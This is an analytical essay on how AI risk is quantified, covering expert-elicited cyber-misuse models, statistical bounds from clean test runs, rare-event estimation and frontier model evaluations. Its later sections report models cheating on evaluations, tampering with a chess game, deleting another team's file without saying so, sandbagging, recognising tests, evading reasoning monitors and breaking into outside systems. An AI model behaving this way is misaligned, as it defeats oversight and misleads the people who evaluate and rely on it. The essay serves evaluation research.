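*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) is one of the first systematic attempts to quantify these risks. The project, led by the research organisation SaferAI, modelled nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. Each model multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance of success and the damage per success. The chance of success is itself the product of the chances of completing each successive step of the attack.

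The researchers first estimated these factors for attackers with little or no AI, then estimated how each would change if attackers had an AI system that could solve particular tasks from two hacking benchmarks. A computer drew values repeatedly from the estimated ranges to produce a distribution of yearly losses. A companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), describes the general method.

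The researchers asked 43 cybersecurity experts to make the estimates, and only nine agreed. These experts covered only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized firms, which could require 50 estimates from each person per round. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers had the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five different experts, and a human expert looked for implausible answers.

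With the best AI of October 2025, estimated losses rose in seven scenarios and fell in two: ransomware attacks on large firms and espionage by top state hackers. The language model's explanation for the falls was that AI tools might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. But its ranges were also much narrower than those in the baseline estimates. Cutting off a long upper tail lowers the average, so some of the apparent drop in risk, and perhaps most of it, came from understating the uncertainty.

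On the scenario that both groups estimated, the human experts predicted a much larger increase in total risk than the language model did, in some cases more than ten times as large. The humans also disagreed with one another, especially about the number of attackers and the damage they would do. One expert's estimate of the number of attackers with AI was a third of the baseline, apparently because they had overlooked the baseline. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions, which seems right. Their higher setting, an AI system that can do all the benchmark tasks, may now be the more relevant one, and the human estimates were most uncertain there.

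### Open assumptions and false precision

The researchers published the numbers anyway because they wanted experts to be able to "pinpoint exactly where they disagree". This is the best argument for rough estimates. If one expert calls a risk "moderate" and another calls it "high", they may not know whether they disagree. But if one thinks that a chatbot's safeguards miss one request in ten and the other thinks one in 100, they can test the safeguards.

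Numbers help in this way only if outsiders can trace how they were calculated. WASH-1400 was full of numbers, but Lewis and colleagues called it "inscrutable" because readers could hardly follow a calculation from start to finish. Its figures looked precise, but readers couldn't see many of the assumptions behind them.

The objection about false precision is strongest when a company's permission to release its product depends on a single number. Koessler and colleagues warn that companies could exploit the uncertainty to produce the result they want, "with an added veneer of plausibility". For example, a company that lowered each of five factors by 37 percent would cut the final estimate by 90 percent, and if each factor were uncertain threefold, nobody could show that any one of them was wrong. Koessler and colleagues suggest asking separate assessors to estimate each step, so that no one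 person can steer the result, and having regulators check the estimates or make their own.

Rough estimates are therefore much better suited to comparing risks and finding weak points than to showing that a model is below a limit. A regulator that sets a limit should allow for error in the estimate. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, call for thresholds with adequate safety margins, and for setting "good, not perfect" thresholds now rather than waiting for better data. In the ransomware example, a regulator who wanted 95 percent confidence that the cost was below $10 million would have to require a middle estimate below about $860,000. The developer could reach that level of confidence by making the model safer or by gathering better evidence to narrow the range. It could also claim a narrower range without better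 evidence, so the regulator would need to check the error bounds as carefully as the estimate.

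## What a run of failure-free tests proves

Testers can put an upper limit on a model's failure rate without guessing the factors behind it. In the simplest case, the model passes every test, and the limit depends only on the number of tests and the confidence the regulator wants. The limit falls slowly as the number of tests grows, however, so supporting a very low one can take more tests than anyone could run.

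### Deriving the rule of three

Suppose a model fails on a fraction p of the inputs in its operating domain, and testers draw n inputs from that domain at random. The model handles each one correctly with probability 1 − p, so if the tests are independent, it passes all of them with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of p at which a clean run would happen only 5 percent of the time:

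(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

After 300 tests without a failure, the upper bound on the model's failure rate is 1 percent at 95 percent confidence. A model with a higher failure rate would have less than a 5 percent chance of passing them all. The probability that this model's failure rate is below 1 percent also depends on how common unsafe models were to begin with, so it need not be 95 percent.

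For 99 percent confidence, the bound is about 4.6/n instead of 3/n. A single failure raises the 95 percent bound to about 4.7/n, so a test plan that allows one failure needs about 470 tests to support the 1 percent limit. Testers have to choose the plan beforehand, because adding tests whenever a failure turns up would give an unsafe model extra chances to pass.

The bound also covers only the failures that graders notice. If they miss half of them, the true bound is 6/n.

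Three million clean tests would put an upper bound of one in a million on the failure rate. A chatbot with a billion uses a day could still average 1,000 failures a day. This may be tolerable if the failures are bad recipes, but not if they are usable instructions for a weapon. To show that the average is below one a day, testers would need three billion clean tests, equal to three days of use.

### Cars and flight computers

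The same arithmetic applies to self-driving cars. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, calculated how far such cars would have to drive to show that they were at least as safe as human drivers. American drivers caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A company's cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 percent confidence that they did no worse. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

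That is the best case, because it assumes no fatal crashes. If the cars killed people at the same rate as human drivers, measuring that rate to within 20 percent would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet. Injuries are much more common than deaths, so a few million miles without an injury would be enough to compare the cars' injury rate with that of human drivers.

A participant in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list discussion among safety engineers, asked why the fleet should have only 100 cars. With 100,000 cars driving an hour a day, 250 days a year, the 8.8 billion miles would take 14 years. This is a fair correction to the 400-year figure, but a company with 100,000 cars on the road has usually released them already, so the public would be taking part in the test. The software would also change many times in 14 years, and Strigini (2025) pointed out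 in the same discussion that RAND's argument assumes that neither the system nor the way it is used changes.

Two papers explained why testing cannot establish the failure rates required of flight software. Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini published one in 1993. The other, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by the NASA engineers Butler and Finelli, considers a system that is allowed a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ during a ten-hour mission. At that rate, engineers testing one copy would wait more than a million years, on average, for the first failure. With 10,000 copies, they would still wait 114 years.

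Engineers had hoped to avoid this by extrapolating from the bugs they fixed. Butler and Finelli tried it with data from an earlier experiment, in which a program's failure probability per input fell from 98 percent to 0.08 percent as programmers removed bugs. If the trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

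Another idea was to have three teams each write a version of a program, then use the majority output. But separately written versions, like a reactor's pumps, can have common-cause failures. When Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, multiple versions failed on the same input far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

Testing may not reveal that two versions of a program tend to fail together. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours and both fail together once in ten million hours. A century of testing would probably include no joint failure, and engineers who then assumed that the versions fail independently would overstate the system's safety more than 300-fold. An AI developer could make the same mistake by multiplying the rate at which a model fails to refuse harmful requests by the rate at which a separate filter misses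 them, if the same odd phrasing defeats both.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked how long a program will keep working after a period without failures. If we know nothing else about it and it has run for t hours, the probability that it will run for another s hours is

t / (t + s)

A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of running for another 1,000 without failing, but only a one in a million chance of running for another billion. Engineers would have to watch it run for a billion hours without failing before it had even odds of running for a billion more.

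Other evidence can help, but it would have to be very strong. An engineer who sees 1,000 hours without failure and wants even odds of a million more must have practically believed, before testing, that the system would run that long. A good development process does not justify such a belief. Even if a method has succeeded in all ten projects that used it, the expected probability that it will succeed in the next is only 11/12. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508, a safety standard for electronic systems, recommends statistical testing while acknowledging how hard it is to demonstrate ultra-high reliability that way.

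AI models are easier to test than flight computers in one respect. Butler and Finelli conceded that testing could work for a system that receives inputs slowly in use but can be tested quickly. A chatbot receives inputs quickly in use, but its developer can run thousands of copies at once, so billions of tests are expensive but possible. If running and grading each test cost one cent, three million would cost $30,000 and three billion would cost $30 million. Finding three billion independent inputs that resemble real use may be harder than paying for the tests.

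### A proposal to certify AI by sampling

In *Bounding the Black Box*, Natan Levy and Gadi Perl propose that regulators certify AI systems on statistical evidence of this kind. In the first stage, a public authority sets the acceptable failure rate, δ, and the operating domain, including the input variations the system must handle. In the second stage, testers sample inputs from the domain and calculate an upper bound on the failure rate. The system passes only if the bound is no higher than δ.

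Separating the stages is a good idea because how many failures society should accept is a political question, and current laws largely leave it to developers. If δ and the domain were on the record, an outsider could repeat the test and show that a certificate was wrong. Testers would need only the system's outputs, not its code or internal numbers.

The second stage is much weaker. Levy and Perl take aviation's 10⁻⁹ as their example and say that a developer can use Hoeffding's inequality to calculate how many samples it needs for 99 percent confidence, but they don't give the number.

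Hoeffding's inequality applies to the average of n independent measurements that each lie between 0 and 1. The probability that the true average exceeds the measured one by t or more is at most

e^(−2nt²)

Even if the testers see no failures, t has to be as small as δ. Setting the probability to 0.01 and t to 10⁻⁹ gives

n = ln(100) / (2 × 10⁻¹⁸) ≈ 2.3 × 10¹⁸

At 1,000 samples a second, this would take about 73 million years. The exact calculation for a run without failures, (1 − 10⁻⁹)ⁿ = 0.01, requires only about 4.6 × 10⁹ samples, which would take 53 days.

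| Failure rate to rule out | Clean tests, 95% confidence | Clean tests, 99% confidence | Hoeffding, 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 459 | 23,026 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 46,000 | 230 million |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 4.6 million | 2.3 trillion |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 4.6 billion | 2.3 × 10¹⁸ |

The difference is so large because Hoeffding's inequality has to hold for measurements that vary as widely as possible, such as coin flips. Rare failures vary much less. To make the bound ten times lower, testers need ten times as many failure-free tests, but with Hoeffding's inequality they need 100 times as many samples. Levy and Perl acknowledge that the inequality is conservative and could keep safe systems off the market, but at 10⁻⁹ it would keep all systems off the market.

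### What the bell curve adds

Levy and Perl's method tries to avoid billions of samples by assuming a normal distribution, or bell curve. Levy developed the method's two tools, RoMA and gRoMA, with other colleagues in earlier work.

To test how reliably the neural network in a car's braking system recognises a pedestrian in a camera image, RoMA makes many small random changes to the image, such as adding glare or noise, and records the network's confidence in its strongest wrong answer each time. It then checks whether these scores follow a normal distribution. If they do not, it transforms them mathematically and checks again. It uses the fitted curve to calculate the probability that a wrong answer would score high enough to count as a failure. gRoMA repeats this for many images, averages the results and uses Hoeffding's inequality to allow for sampling error.

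A normal curve fitted to only 1,000 samples can give a failure probability of 10⁻⁹, even if none of the samples came close to failing. On a normal distribution, about one score in a billion lies more than six standard deviations above the average, while a sample of 1,000 will usually contain few scores more than three standard deviations above it. The testers therefore have no observations in the range where failures would occur, and their estimate depends on the assumption that scores there still follow a normal distribution.

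Checking the visible part of the curve cannot confirm the rest. For example, Student's t-distribution with ten degrees of freedom is hard to tell from a normal distribution in a sample of 100, but it puts about 27,000 times as much probability beyond six standard deviations.

On small networks for aircraft collision avoidance, where exact verification is feasible, RoMA's estimates were within 1 percent of the true values. In a test with random typing errors, it estimated a language model's robustness at 94.44 percent when the true figure was 94.61 percent. These results are encouraging for ordinary failure rates, but an error of 0.17 percentage points is 1.7 million times as large as a failure rate of 10⁻⁹.

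The scores in the typing-error experiments often failed the normality check. For such cases, Levy and Perl suggest choosing a similar set of variations that passes it, such as replacing words with near-synonyms instead of changing letters. They want the certificate to state which inputs it leaves out. But the inputs it covers would still depend partly on what suits the statistics, and it could leave out typing errors, which real users make.

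Even if every bell curve were exactly right, gRoMA would still have to use Hoeffding's inequality to generalise from the images it sampled to all the others. With 1,000 images and 99 percent confidence, the inequality adds a margin of 4.8 percentage points, however low the failure rate around each image. The procedure as described therefore could not certify a rate of 10⁻⁹.

The units also don't match, because Levy and Perl set δ at 10⁻⁹ per hour of operation but their tests measure failures per input. A camera that takes ten images a second produces 36,000 an hour, so if any wrong image could cause an accident, the limit per image would be about 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁴. A failure-free run would then need about 1.7 × 10¹⁴ images. That limit may be too strict, because a car can recover from one bad frame. But consecutive frames look alike, so a car that misses a pedestrian in one may well miss the same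 pedestrian in the next. Converting between the two rates requires a model of how image errors lead to crashes, which Levy and Perl do not provide. Their braking example also contains no test data.

A regulator could keep the first stage and replace the second with a count of failures. At a δ of one in 10,000, the regulator would need 46,000 failure-free tests for 99 percent confidence, without assuming a bell curve. Running that many tests is feasible for many AI systems, although the limit is 100,000 times looser than aviation's.

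### When the bound no longer applies

All these bounds assume that inputs in use come from the same distribution as the test inputs. An attacker deliberately breaks this assumption. If one prompt in a billion makes a model give dangerous help, random tests will almost certainly miss it, but someone who finds that prompt can use it repeatedly. Levy and Perl exclude malicious attacks from what their certificate covers, so it would provide little evidence about the weapons example, in which the people asking are trying to make the model fail.

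Attackers may not need much skill. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five safety-trained models. Chatbots usually pick their words partly at random, so the same request can get different answers. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most predictable answer, it responded harmfully to 1.6 percent of the requests. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74 percent of the requests produced at least one harmful answer.

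Small changes in wording also had large effects. Angell and colleagues had another model rephrase the requests without trying to trick anyone. For one request about spreading xenophobia, the estimated probability of a harmful answer from Qwen2.5-7B rose from 0.02 percent to 45 percent. Thousands of failure-free tests with one phrasing can therefore be poor evidence about how a model will respond to another phrasing.

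Ordinary changes in use can invalidate a bound too. Suppose a chatbot fails on one in a million everyday questions but one in 100 questions about drug doses. If dose questions make up 0.01 percent of its use, it fails about twice in a million questions. If a hospital adopts it and dose questions rise to 5 percent, it fails about 500 times in a million, even though the model hasn't changed. Littlewood and Strigini made this point about operating systems, whose reliability differed greatly from one site to another.

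When a developer changes a model, the old tests are no longer direct evidence about the new version. A fix for one failure can introduce another, and Littlewood and Strigini noted that there is no limit to how much worse a bad fix could make a program. Levy and Perl would require a new certificate after every material update, which is sensible, but a developer that updates its model monthly would need a full set of failure-free tests each month. Even an unchanged model may behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested.

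### Estimating rare failures from smaller samples

Because direct testing requires so many samples, researchers have looked for ways to estimate the rate of rare failures from fewer. Some of these methods work well, within limits.

One approach is to extrapolate from the worst results in a small test. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, most of them at Anthropic, start by estimating each query's elicitation probability, the probability p that a single answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. This is more informative than a pass or fail, because a query that the model answered safely may still have a one in 50 chance of going wrong. They then convert each probability to a score:

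ψ = −ln(−ln p)

Extreme value theory suggests that the score of the worst of n queries often rises linearly with ln n. Jones and colleagues fit a line to the ten highest scores and extend it to the number of queries expected in use.

When the researchers used their method to forecast misuse at 90,000 queries from a sample of 900, 86 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. The method underestimated the worst query's risk 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. In forecasts of how often queries would exceed a danger level, the bell curve was typically wrong by a factor of more than 1,000, compared with about six for the researchers' method. Levy and Perl apply their bell curve to a different quantity, but these results are a good reason to distrust bell curves far from the data.

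Jones and colleagues made forecasts for at most 1,000 times the size of the original test, because checking them required real data at the larger scale. In most of the misuse experiments, they calculated the probability of one particular harmful sentence or keyword, which takes much less work than sampling and grading whole answers. They did not study changes in how the model is used or attackers who adapt to it.

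Importance sampling instead deliberately makes the failure more common, then corrects for the change. Angell and colleagues alter a model's internal activity so that it gives harmful answers more often. They sample answers from the altered version and weight each by how much less likely the original was to give it. If the altered version answers harmfully 50 times in 500, and the original was 1,000 times less likely to give each of those answers, the original's estimated rate of harmful answers is 50 ÷ 1,000 ÷ 500, or one in 10,000.

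Angell and colleagues matched the results of direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and could estimate rates of about one in 10,000 from 500 samples. Their reference values came from 10,000 samples per request, so they could not check much lower estimates in the same way. The method needs access to the model's weights, and it relies on another AI model to judge which answers are harmful.

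Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, checked estimates of much rarer events. They trained a copy of the model to produce the event more often, but kept it close enough to the original for the weights to stay stable. They tested this on more than 300 events, some with probabilities as low as 10⁻⁹, whose probabilities they could establish independently. In one group of tests, for events with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁷, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as direct sampling, even counting training.

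After training, they needed only 128 samples per estimate on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. For events with a probability below 10⁻⁷, 95 percent of estimates were typically within a factor of about 16 of the true value. The larger of their two models had only 2.6 billion parameters, and they tested events they could easily verify, such as whether certain words appeared in the output. Harmful behaviour by an agent would be harder to define and check.

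Importance sampling can make a model look safer than it is. If the altered model learns only some of the ways to cause a failure, the samples may miss the others and the estimate will probably be too low. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found that existing methods sometimes returned an estimate of zero for very rare events. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample only from the original model and repeatedly shift effort towards partly written answers that seem to be heading for a failure.

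A regulator without access to a model's weights could use the method in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026). They test many prompts, keep those with the worst results, create variations of them and repeat. If each round keeps the worst tenth, three rounds reach behaviour with a probability of about one in 1,000. They needed as few as 200 evaluations, and the method worked on GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. But Eshra and colleagues measured only excessively long and repetitive answers, and generated the prompts with a mathematical procedure. They warn that the results are for comparing models under controlled conditions and do not show how often the behaviour occurs in real use.

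A regulator could use any of these methods to decide where to test further, but would need a safety margin to use one to show compliance. If estimates can be 16 times too low, a developer would need an estimate below about 6 × 10⁻¹¹ to show compliance with a limit of 10⁻⁹. Yang and colleagues did not check their method on events that rare.

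## Full model evaluations

Counting failures works when testers can define a failure exactly and run the same kind of test thousands of times. Before a release, developers and regulators also want to know what a determined user could do with a model, or what the model could do if it acted on its own. To find out, evaluators run fewer, more elaborate tests and then judge what the results mean.

### From a threat to a decision

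GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November 2026, makes a good example because both the company and a government institute published tests of it.

Evaluators first choose which threats to test for. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which describes the company's tests and safeguards, covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI self-improvement, in which a model speeds up the development of better models. OpenAI judges the model's abilities in these areas against two capability thresholds, High and Critical, and chooses tests for each threshold it wants to assess.

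Evaluators next turn the threat into a task. A hacking test with a planted weakness shows only that a model can find what the designers hid. The UK AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) used a harder task called Zero Energy, a simulated company network that its designers planned around likely threats and put through a security review. They left no intentional way in, so the model had to discover one.

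Evaluators then try to draw out the model's best performance, a step called elicitation. The institute switched off the model's cyber safeguards to measure what the model could do, including tasks it would refuse for public users. Evaluators also give a model tools, time and repeated attempts. If a model completes a task one time in five, a single attempt will miss that ability 80 percent of the time, but the chance of missing it falls to 7 percent with 12 attempts.

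In Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), the model broke into a test network without human help in all 12 runs. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing. Twelve runs at that price would cost about $600, so most of the expense of such an evaluation probably lies in building the network and checking what the model did.

The institute ran two older models for comparison. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded 11 times before an unrelated technical problem stopped its last run, and that GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The comparison is useful because a setup error had given GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. If GPT-5.6 Sol had the same advantage, the error alone was not enough for a model to succeed.

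Twelve successes in 12 runs support, with 95 percent confidence, a success rate of at least 78 percent on Zero Energy's network, which nobody was defending. These runs don't establish a success rate against real companies, whose networks are different and whose security staff may notice an intruder.

The developer then compares the results with the threshold. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a detailed commentary on the system card, quotes OpenAI's conclusion that both GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity and the High threshold for biological and chemical risks. OpenAI also concluded that Astra met the High threshold for self-improvement. This comparison takes judgment as well as arithmetic. OpenAI says its cyber tests "inform" the assessment, which leaves its staff to decide how much each result should count.

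Finally, the company decides what to do. OpenAI released both models with what it called its strongest safeguards yet and tightened its internal security. Someone then has to test the safeguards. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that the security company launched in December 2026, puts the chance that a single attempt to get help with biological weapons from GPT-6.2 Astra succeeds at 2.9 percent. If attempts were independent, someone who tried 24 times would have an even chance of succeeding. The developer therefore also has to notice and stop people who keep trying.

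### The missing theory

Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Benchmarks* that regulators should not rely on tests like these to certify that a model is safe. They mainly criticize benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions with a scoring method.

Regulators want benchmarks to work like crash tests. If a car protects its passengers in a crash at 100 km/h, engineers expect it to protect them at 60 km/h, even if they never tested that speed. They can predict this because they understand the forces involved, so they know which differences between the test and the road matter.

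Nobody has a comparable theory for deep learning, the method behind current AI models. A model's answer depends on billions of correlations picked up in training, and nobody knows which features of a question will change the answer. The model may also pass a test by using a shortcut. For example, a medical model could learn to recognise which hospital's scanner produced an image and use that to predict which patients were more likely to be ill, without learning much about the disease. It would score well until another hospital used it. Stanovsky and colleagues conclude that, without a causal theory, a good score cannot establish a limit on how badly a model will behave elsewhere.

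Researchers tested how fragile the scores are with 160 dangerous requests from an existing benchmark, AIR-Bench. They placed each request inside 20 slight variations of a set of instructions, some of which differed only in capital letters, punctuation or a few words. They gave every version to 11 models and had another AI model judge the 35,200 answers.

For most models, the safety score varied by at least five percentage points between the best and worst wording, and for Mixtral 8x7B it varied by as much as 20. Qwen2-7B refused a request about smuggling cocaine under one set of instructions and answered it under another.

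These results are less dramatic than the examples suggest. Five percentage points is eight requests out of 160, and the best and worst of 20 wordings will usually differ somewhat by chance. For a typical model, about a quarter of the pairs of wordings compared differed by more than chance would explain. The researchers also tested fairly small models, not the most capable ones. Still, Angell and colleagues found much larger effects when they reworded requests, so the problem is real. A tester can reduce it by trying many wordings and reporting the worst result as well as the average.

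That would not answer the deeper argument about causes, but a test can be linked to later behaviour without a causal theory. Pollsters can predict an election without knowing why people vote as they do, provided they sample voters well. Statistical bounds on AI failures work the same way. Gadi Perl, one of Stanovsky's co-authors, also co-wrote the proposal to certify AI by sampling. But when the users, questions or tools change, a regulator needs some idea of which changes matter, and Stanovsky and colleagues are right that the theory for this is missing.

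They propose that regulators classify applications instead. High-risk uses, such as medical diagnosis, would need oversight by a human expert and audits of the system's real outputs, while lower-risk uses would need warnings and disclaimers. This could work well for a hospital that buys a diagnostic tool. It is harder to apply to a general-purpose model that might help with a cyberattack, because the danger depends on what one user does with the model, not on the application the company sells.

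### What one success proves

Tests of dangerous abilities avoid much of this objection, because evaluators need only one genuine success to show that a model can do something. GPT-6.2 Astra's runs prove that it can break into at least one carefully designed network that nobody was defending, and evaluators can conclude this without a theory of how the model works.

Showing that a model cannot do something is much harder than showing that it can, because the claim covers every prompt, tool and method that anyone might try. If GPT-6.2 Astra had failed all 12 runs, it might have lacked the ability, or it might have needed better tools or more time. An imperfect test can therefore reveal a dangerous ability but cannot rule one out. This is awkward for regulators, because a company that wants to release a model with few safeguards has to argue that the model lacks dangerous abilities.

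Evaluators can strengthen that argument by making the test easier than the real task. A model that fails with its safeguards off, plenty of time and no defenders would probably also fail against a guarded company. Crash tests support a similar inference from high speeds to lower ones. The inference from easier tasks to harder ones is reasonable evidence but less reliable, because AI models sometimes fail at things that people find easy and succeed at things that people find hard.

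### How developers can influence the results

Developers want high scores on tests of good behaviour, and they can get them by training a model on similar questions. Gray Swan keeps its test questions private to keep them out of training data.

A score can also rise for reasons that have little to do with safety. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* cites a 2024 study by Ren and colleagues, who found that many benchmarks meant to measure harmlessness mostly tracked general capability. A company could therefore train a more capable model and present its higher score as progress on safety.

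Developers have the opposite incentive when a test measures dangerous abilities, because a low score may spare them extra duties. They can get a low score without cheating by testing half-heartedly, with poor tools and few attempts. Outsiders who see only the score cannot tell whether the model was weak or the testers made little effort, which is one reason evaluators' access and independence matter.

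Developers can also choose what to publish. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users. Microsoft fixed the immediate problems but never published a report on the incident. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* cites this omission as an example of selective disclosure.

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 results show that developers sometimes publish bad news about their own models. The company put the models at the Critical threshold and reported that they were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when describing their work. It also disclosed that the models had become less resistant to jailbreaks, prompts designed to defeat safety training, during development, and said it had adjusted them in response. These admissions make the document more credible, although readers still cannot know what OpenAI left out.

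### Models that cheat

Even an honest developer can get a misleading result if the model passes a test without doing the task. The AI Security Institute's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as taking a shortcut to the goal by going outside a task's scope or breaking its rules. Every model the institute checked tried to cheat in some of the cyber tests. Some searched the internet for solutions, and others attacked systems outside the task.

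In one case, the institute had accidentally made a task impossible. The model kept trying to cheat, and eventually ran code on an outside service to try to reach the institute's evaluation systems. This set off a security alert but caused no damage.

When asked, models did not reliably admit to cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often did not mention it either. The institute therefore has people read the transcripts before it publishes capability results, but evaluators may not have time for this before a release. The institute reports that cheating significantly affected an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol by METR, a nonprofit evaluator.

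Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, measured how much cheating can inflate scores. He gave 22 models 23 hacking tasks under three sets of instructions and audited all 1,518 attempts. With ordinary instructions, the models passed 41.5 percent of the tasks on average but solved only 26.1 percent honestly, so more than a third of the passes involved cheating. Some models' scores were up to five times too high. Explicit prohibitions and warnings cut the cheating rate from 33.0 to 8.5 percent, but eight models still passed some tasks by cheating under the strictest instructions.

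Earlier audits had found far less cheating. NIST, the American standards agency, found it in 0.3 percent of logs from Cybench, a set of hacking tasks. Its staff checked each case by hand but warned that their detection tool could have missed others. NIST's figure is also a share of all logs, whereas Kouremetis's is a share of passes. Even so, he points out that Anthropic reported nearly perfect Cybench scores for Claude Opus 4.6 without an audit for cheating.

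Cheating weakens the argument that one success proves an ability, because someone first has to check how the model succeeded. But a model that cheats by breaking into the evaluation software has shown that it has a different dangerous ability and will use it without permission.

Models also cheat outside hacking tests. *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) describes a 2025 experiment by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 had to win at chess against a program it could not beat fairly. o3 tampered with the game in 88 percent of its runs.

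Gray Swan's tracker measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up storage deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated | Chemical safeguards broken, per attempt | Biological safeguards broken, per attempt |
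|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 5.7% | 6.2% |

Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest cheating rate of the 20 models, at 62.8 percent. There were only 25 scenarios, so the gap between the two OpenAI models means little, but sampling error cannot explain a gap of more than 60 percentage points. Greater ability evidently does not make cheating unavoidable. The AI Security Institute also found no clear relationship between ability and cheating, and thinks that a developer's training methods matter a great deal.

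### Models that recognise tests

A low cheating rate is less reassuring if the model can tell a test from real use. GPT-6.2 Astra has the lowest cheating rate in Gray Swan's test, but OpenAI reported that it showed more signs of recognising evaluations than GPT-6 Astra did. It may rarely cheat, or it may behave better when it recognises a test, and we can't tell which from the rate alone. Some carmakers programmed vehicles to detect emissions tests, but a model could learn to recognise evaluations without anyone intending it.

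Models can also perform below their ability, which evaluators call sandbagging. Kovacs (2026), in *OpenAI Finds GPT-6 Astra Quietly Holding Back on Internal Red-Teaming, Exploit Tasks*, reports that GPT-6 Astra underperformed on safety research tasks such as red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. OpenAI's monitoring mostly missed this. Sandbagging makes a low score on a dangerous task even weaker evidence that a model lacks the ability, because better tools and more time will not help if the model holds back. When GPT-6.2's results on some biology tests fell slightly, Mowshowitz worried that sandbagging might be part of the reason.

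One response is to make tests look more like ordinary work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a forecast of misbehaviour based on simulated use of the company's coding tool, Codex. The simulations are modelled on OpenAI's own traffic, so they should be harder to recognise as tests than invented scenarios. Evaluators can also monitor a model's written reasoning for signs that it has noticed the test, but in some of OpenAI's tests, GPT-6.2 Astra evaded such monitoring better than its predecessor.

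### When results change a decision

Despite these weaknesses, evaluations have led developers to delay or cancel releases. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in the model it later released as GPT-6 Astra. The company expanded its safety tests and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). It did not wait for proof that the model was dangerous, which is a sensible rule when tests can show that an ability exists but not that it is absent.

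OpenAI published the model's system card on 3 September, almost four weeks after that announcement. An accident during testing also contributed to the delay, and it shows that evaluating models with strong hacking skills can put other people at risk. GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI learned of the break-in a week later and paused the training of new models for two weeks while it improved its monitoring and isolated its test systems.

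According to its safety overview of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI also introduced an alignment evaluation that tests whether a model behaves as its developer intends and could block the model even from internal use.

The clearest case came on 28 September, when OpenAI confirmed a Wall Street Journal report from earlier that day that it would not release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that it had shown a high level of deception and had gone beyond what it was asked to do without checking back. Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, adds that it did worse than GPT-6 Astra on two evaluations, one testing whether it stayed within authorised limits and the other whether it reported its actions accurately.

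By cancelling the model, OpenAI gave up a release it had planned for October. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that people expected a major improvement, especially on tasks without human assistance. A company that treated its evaluations as a formality would probably have released the model.

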